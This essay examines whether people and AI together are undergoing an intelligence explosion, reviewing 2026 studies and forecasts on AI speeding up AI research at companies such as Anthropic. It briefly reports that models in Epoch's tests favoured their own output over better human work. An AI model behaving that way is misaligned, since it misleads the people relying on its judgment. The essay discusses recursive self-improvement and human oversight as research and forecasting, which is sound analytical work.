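Humanity's progress looks different to anyone who has missed it. One commenter on Benthall's post agreed that humanity faces diminishing returns, but added that compared with hunter-gatherers "we might as well be a Singularity". In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that someone from 1517 would not recognize the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Whether or not progress over those five centuries was linear,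 it led to a solution that person could not have understood.

People who live through the growth mostly keep up with it, since they learn the new physics at school and buy the new machines. When a whole civilization improves, it leaves behind only earlier generations and the people it has excluded, whereas Good's explosion was supposed to leave human intelligence far behind. The main thing missing from Tyler's version seems to be that humans are left behind, which depends on who takes part in the growth as well as on its speed.

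When speed is measured against an observer, the same growth can be an explosion for one observer and not for another. If the abilities of AI systems doubled every month, a person would have no time to retrain before her new skills were out of date. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as she does would experience that month as about eight years, and might find the change manageable. The returns exponent is the same for every observer, but by that measure an explosion can take a million years.

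Much of the disagreement over whether an explosion is "already" happening is therefore about words. Tyler, Chollet and Yudkowsky all accept that civilization has improved its own ability to solve problems. Tyler calls this an intelligence explosion, Chollet calls it an expansion, and Yudkowsky reserves "explosion" for much faster improvement. They could settle this by saying which system they mean and how fast it has to grow.

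They would still disagree about what happens next. Tyler expects machines to replace people in the loop with no sudden change of pace, while Yudkowsky expects a sharp change. Hanson's argument from the imaginary company UberTool implies that no small part of the world could get far ahead of the rest, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI might. These are predictions about where the crossover lies for something smaller than civilization, and whether they are correct doesn't depend on what we call the system.

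The searcher gains little from drawing the boundary around the whole civilization. She is part of a civilization that improves itself, and each new version of the search engine lets her do more. But if she stopped searching, the search engine would improve just as fast. She is in a similar position to the Sumerian scribe, who worked in a system more capable than he was but did not become more intelligent by belonging to it.

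## When the tool is an AI that can do research

A search engine finds advice on how to learn, but the searcher has to choose which advice to try, test it and judge whether it worked. An AI research agent can do part of each of these steps. It can propose a change, write and run a program to test it, and compare the results.

An AI model can also work on its own successor. If it finds a better way to train models, its developer can use that method to train the next one, whereas a person who finds good study advice with a search engine doesn't improve the search engine. *From AGI to ASI* adds that this feedback can begin before AI does all the research, because a model already contributes when it writes or selects training data for the next one.

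The searcher can't run this loop herself, because she lacks the chips to train a better model and usually lacks access to the model's weights. Researchers at AI companies have both, along with the latest models. If any combination of people and tools was undergoing an intelligence explosion in late 2026, it was most likely a team at one of these companies.

### One round of AI research

Suppose a team at an AI company wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of training data. A round of research might go like this:

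1. Someone decides that the problem is worth working on.
2. Someone proposes an experiment, such as training two small models on different mixtures of web pages and code.
3. Someone writes the code.
4. Chips train the small models, which takes hours or days.
5. Someone interprets the results and chooses the next experiment, which starts again at step 2.
6. After many experiments, someone decides whether the improvement will hold up in a much larger model, where a mistake costs far more.
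7. The company trains the new model, tests it and puts it to work on the next round.

By late 2026, AI agents could do much of steps 2 to 5 once someone had given them a problem and a way to score the results. People still mattered most at the beginning and end of the round. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, though uncertain, thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

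Models are better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The models anticipated the broad directions of work published in 2026 about as well as human researchers did, but were far worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. This scoring penalizes good ideas that nobody pursued, so it measures how closely the proposals match what researchers chose to do more than how good the proposals are.

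People often disagree about which questions are good, too. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, looking for pairs on which experienced researchers agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that researchers would agree with the benchmark's choices only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

AI also does poorly at designing tests for the finished model. METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Bad tests would harm the whole loop because the company would not know which changes to keep.

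### Models that choose their own experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they code. A "Researcher" decided what to try, and a "Coder" wrote the program, ran it and reported back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether its Researcher was a person or a model. The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data for language models. The Researcher could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours on each task, running one experiment at a time, and had 120 hours in total.

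Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. The experts had spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject, but they could not use AI to choose or interpret experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what an expert achieved with 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much.

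The efficiency of leading models, meaning how quickly they reached a given result, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. An intelligence explosion would eventually need better results as well as quicker ones.

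The tasks were also easy to score and gave quick feedback. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report similarly fast progress on METR's largely software tasks. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

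Results are worse on work that is hard to score automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an improvement loop because a model that can't recognize better work will build on the wrong version.

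### How much faster people work with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time, but the tasks on which they could use it took 19 percent longer.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The others took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

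METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose nine tasks take ten hours each with or without AI, and a tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, or 16 percent. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no effect.

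Asking people directly avoids this problem but relies on their judgment. In a survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts that the gains were this large, and the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone does the same task, so nobody can hold tasks back. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

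This pilot is close to the test Yudkowsky proposed for Intel, in which the same engineers would get either better or worse computers. He guessed that ten years of progress in computers would shorten an 18-month doubling by one month. In METR's pilot, a newer model shortened the work by 45 percent. The task was also part of AI research, so this kind of gain can be reinvested. However, making a script run faster is unusually easy to measure, and a newer model probably helps less with a whole research project.

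Speeding up one part of research can move the delay to another. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI had apparently helped many of them produce ideas faster than they could test them. AI research has an advantage over biology or chemistry here because agents can run many of its experiments themselves, although the experiments still need time on chips.

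### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on a whole loop comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

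The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it covers only benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

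- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. With the same computing power, a pace 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
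- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace may take about 10 times as much labor as people would supply alone.

This matches the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. But the figure depends heavily on assuming that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor had a weight of 0.8 and computing power 0.2, the second step would give 2.4 to 3.9 times instead of 4 to 9.

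Counting code may overstate how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa of METR tries to measure the speed-up this way in an essay on Anthropic's researchers. One objection in the discussion of his essay is that when code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on work other than coding, and code can't replace that work. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of useful code she produces. If she produces eight times as much code, either code has replaced some of the other work or much of the extra code is worth little.

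Even a real doubling of the pace of research does not show that an explosion is under way. If AI had first made research 50 percent faster and the feedback factor k were 0.5, further rounds would bring the total speed-up to 100 percent but no higher.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of whether AI will soon do all AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor gets more research done, and more research produces better models.

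Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he used to. He also thinks the doubling at Anthropic refutes the strictest view of computing power as a bottleneck, which implies that extra labor would have made little difference. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He now considers an explosion moderately more likely than before, though he thinks it could go either way. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

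### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

A person working with AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

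The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while the two together were right 69 percent of the time. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, while people who are worse tend to overrule it when it is right.

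In most of these experiments, people chose between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was a small gain instead of a loss, though the gain could have been due to chance. Research involves both kinds of work, so the overall average is a poor guide to it.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. In a trial first reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. AI models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who could consult the same models did so in less than 35 percent of cases, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the model's answers.

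TasteVal offers a closer comparison for AI research, although Jaffe and Sherburn did not design it for this purpose. It compared human experts using a tool, the AI Coder, with Opus 5.5 using the same tool. Opus 5.5 was more efficient. But the experts could not ask Opus 5.5 for suggestions, although a researcher at an AI company normally would. The best combination might be a person who occasionally vetoes a bad experiment and otherwise leaves the model alone, but TasteVal did not test this.

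Epoch's results suggest that people can still contribute to open-ended work. If models pick their own output over better human work, a person who can tell which is better improves the result by making the choice instead.

Such an advantage can disappear, as it did in chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at using their programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Good's partnership, in which the person supplies the imagination and the machine does the calculation, therefore no longer works in chess.

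### How long people will stay in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that people should stay involved in AI research, because autonomous self-improvement is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They propose training models specifically to do AI research with people, from finding ideas to running experiments, so that both get better at it. They expect this to be faster and safer.

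A company could keep people in the loop to catch dangerous mistakes even if they slowed the research down. But keeping them there for speed makes sense only if they speed the research up more than they delay it. They might not delay it at all. If an experiment takes a day on the chips and the researcher needs an hour to plan the next one, she can plan it while the first one runs. She delays the work only when the agents finish before she has decided what they should do next.

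In an exercise by METR (2026), a few people planned two days of work as if they had agents with a time horizon 17 times as long as that of the best models of February 2026. Most thought they would get three to five times as much done as with the February models. They no longer had time to develop ideas before trying them, because the imagined agents could build a rough version within a couple of hours.

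The organizer calculated that a threefold speed-up would make people's speed proportional to the time horizon raised to the power 0.39. Doubling the time horizon would then make them only 31 percent faster. Making them twice as fast would take about 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at METR's current rate of 3.6 months per doubling. These numbers are guesses from a game, but they illustrate how a person with an improving tool can speed up much more slowly than the tool improves.

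Many forecasters expect people to leave the loop soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

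They made this change mainly because METR's estimates imply that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up too, predicting 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and concludes that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

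These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about a single company. They also assume that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of the round, where the evidence that AI can do the work is weakest.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by progress in capabilities. This doesn't directly contradict the forecasters, because an AI company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals and courts took decades to adapt.

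The two sides come closer to disagreeing about open-ended work. Kapoor and his coauthors see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of what people still do in AI research is open-ended, such as choosing problems and deciding whether a result matters. If the gap persists, people will remain involved for longer than Lifland and his colleagues expect, and their part of the work will limit how fast the research goes.

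### Taking away the person, then the tool

We can find out what is driving the growth by imagining that we take away the person, then the tool, and seeing which loss stops it. Without the searcher, the search engine does nothing for her project, and without the search engine, she keeps learning, but more slowly. Her gains were leveling off anyway, so there was no explosion for either loss to stop.

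If she uses a commercial AI agent instead, her own projects may speed up a great deal, but she would lose most of that speed-up without the agent. She is only a customer, and the agent's next version would arrive on the same day without her. Any growth therefore comes from the developer's loop.

At an AI company, both losses would hurt. Suppose, following Cotra, that AI multiplies research labor by 10, and that algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as they used to. Without AI, labor would fall to a tenth of what it was, and the pace of discovery would fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Algorithms would then improve at about 80 percent of their old pace, because researchers would already have found the easy ideas. They would still make progress, but it would no longer speed up.

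Removing the people would probably slow the company's progress more, though nobody has measured how far it would fall. The agents could continue with the problems they already had, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most. By this test, the system that was speeding up in late 2026 was people and AI together.

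However, the test is too generous, because it counts anything that growth depends on, even if that thing isn't growing itself. The company would also stop if someone cut off its electricity, but the electricity isn't undergoing an intelligence explosion. A better test is to keep both parts but stop one of them from improving.

If Anthropic had to use its October 2026 models forever, its researchers would keep their tenfold boost, but the boost would stop growing, and progress would slow down again as ideas got harder to find. If the researchers stopped improving but the models kept improving, the acceleration could continue, at least for a while. That is roughly what has happened so far if, as Cotra assumes, the human workforce has grown at about its old rate while the labor supplied by AI has grown much faster. The process therefore looks more like an AI speeding up with people's help, even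 though the AI can't yet do without them.

Engelbart would have objected that as tools improve, people learn what to delegate, how to check agents' work and how to organize a team around them. Some of the gain that Cotra credits to AI may come from these skills and methods. A company could test this by giving its latest model to two groups of equally good researchers, one with a year's practice in directing agents and one with none. If the practiced group were several times as fast and its lead grew with every new model, people would be contributing to the growth as well as making it possible.

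The forecasters' milestones are removal tests too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that a company would fire its human software engineers before it would give up using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone uses the same comparison for research. But a company can reach either milestone while its people still contribute to progress. Suppose it makes 10 units of progress a year with both people and AI, 6 with AI alone and 3 with people alone. It would rather keep the AI than the people, but firing the people would still reduce its progress by 40 percent. People remain part of what drives the growth until progress would accelerate just as much without them.

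If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, people and AI will have sped up together for about two years, starting in late 2025. At twice the old pace, those two years would bring about four years' worth of progress. The steepest growth in their forecast comes later, when people contribute little or nothing.

People and AI together could still undergo an intelligence explosion if the people supplied something that AI could amplify without limit but not replace. In late 2026, the best candidate was the choice of research problems. A single good question can keep a million agents busy, and better agents will get more out of it, but they will also finish sooner and need another. If people can come up with only a fixed number of good questions a year, growth can keep accelerating only as long as each answer brings a larger improvement than the last. And if the agents learn to choose questions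 as well as people do, growth will no longer depend on people.
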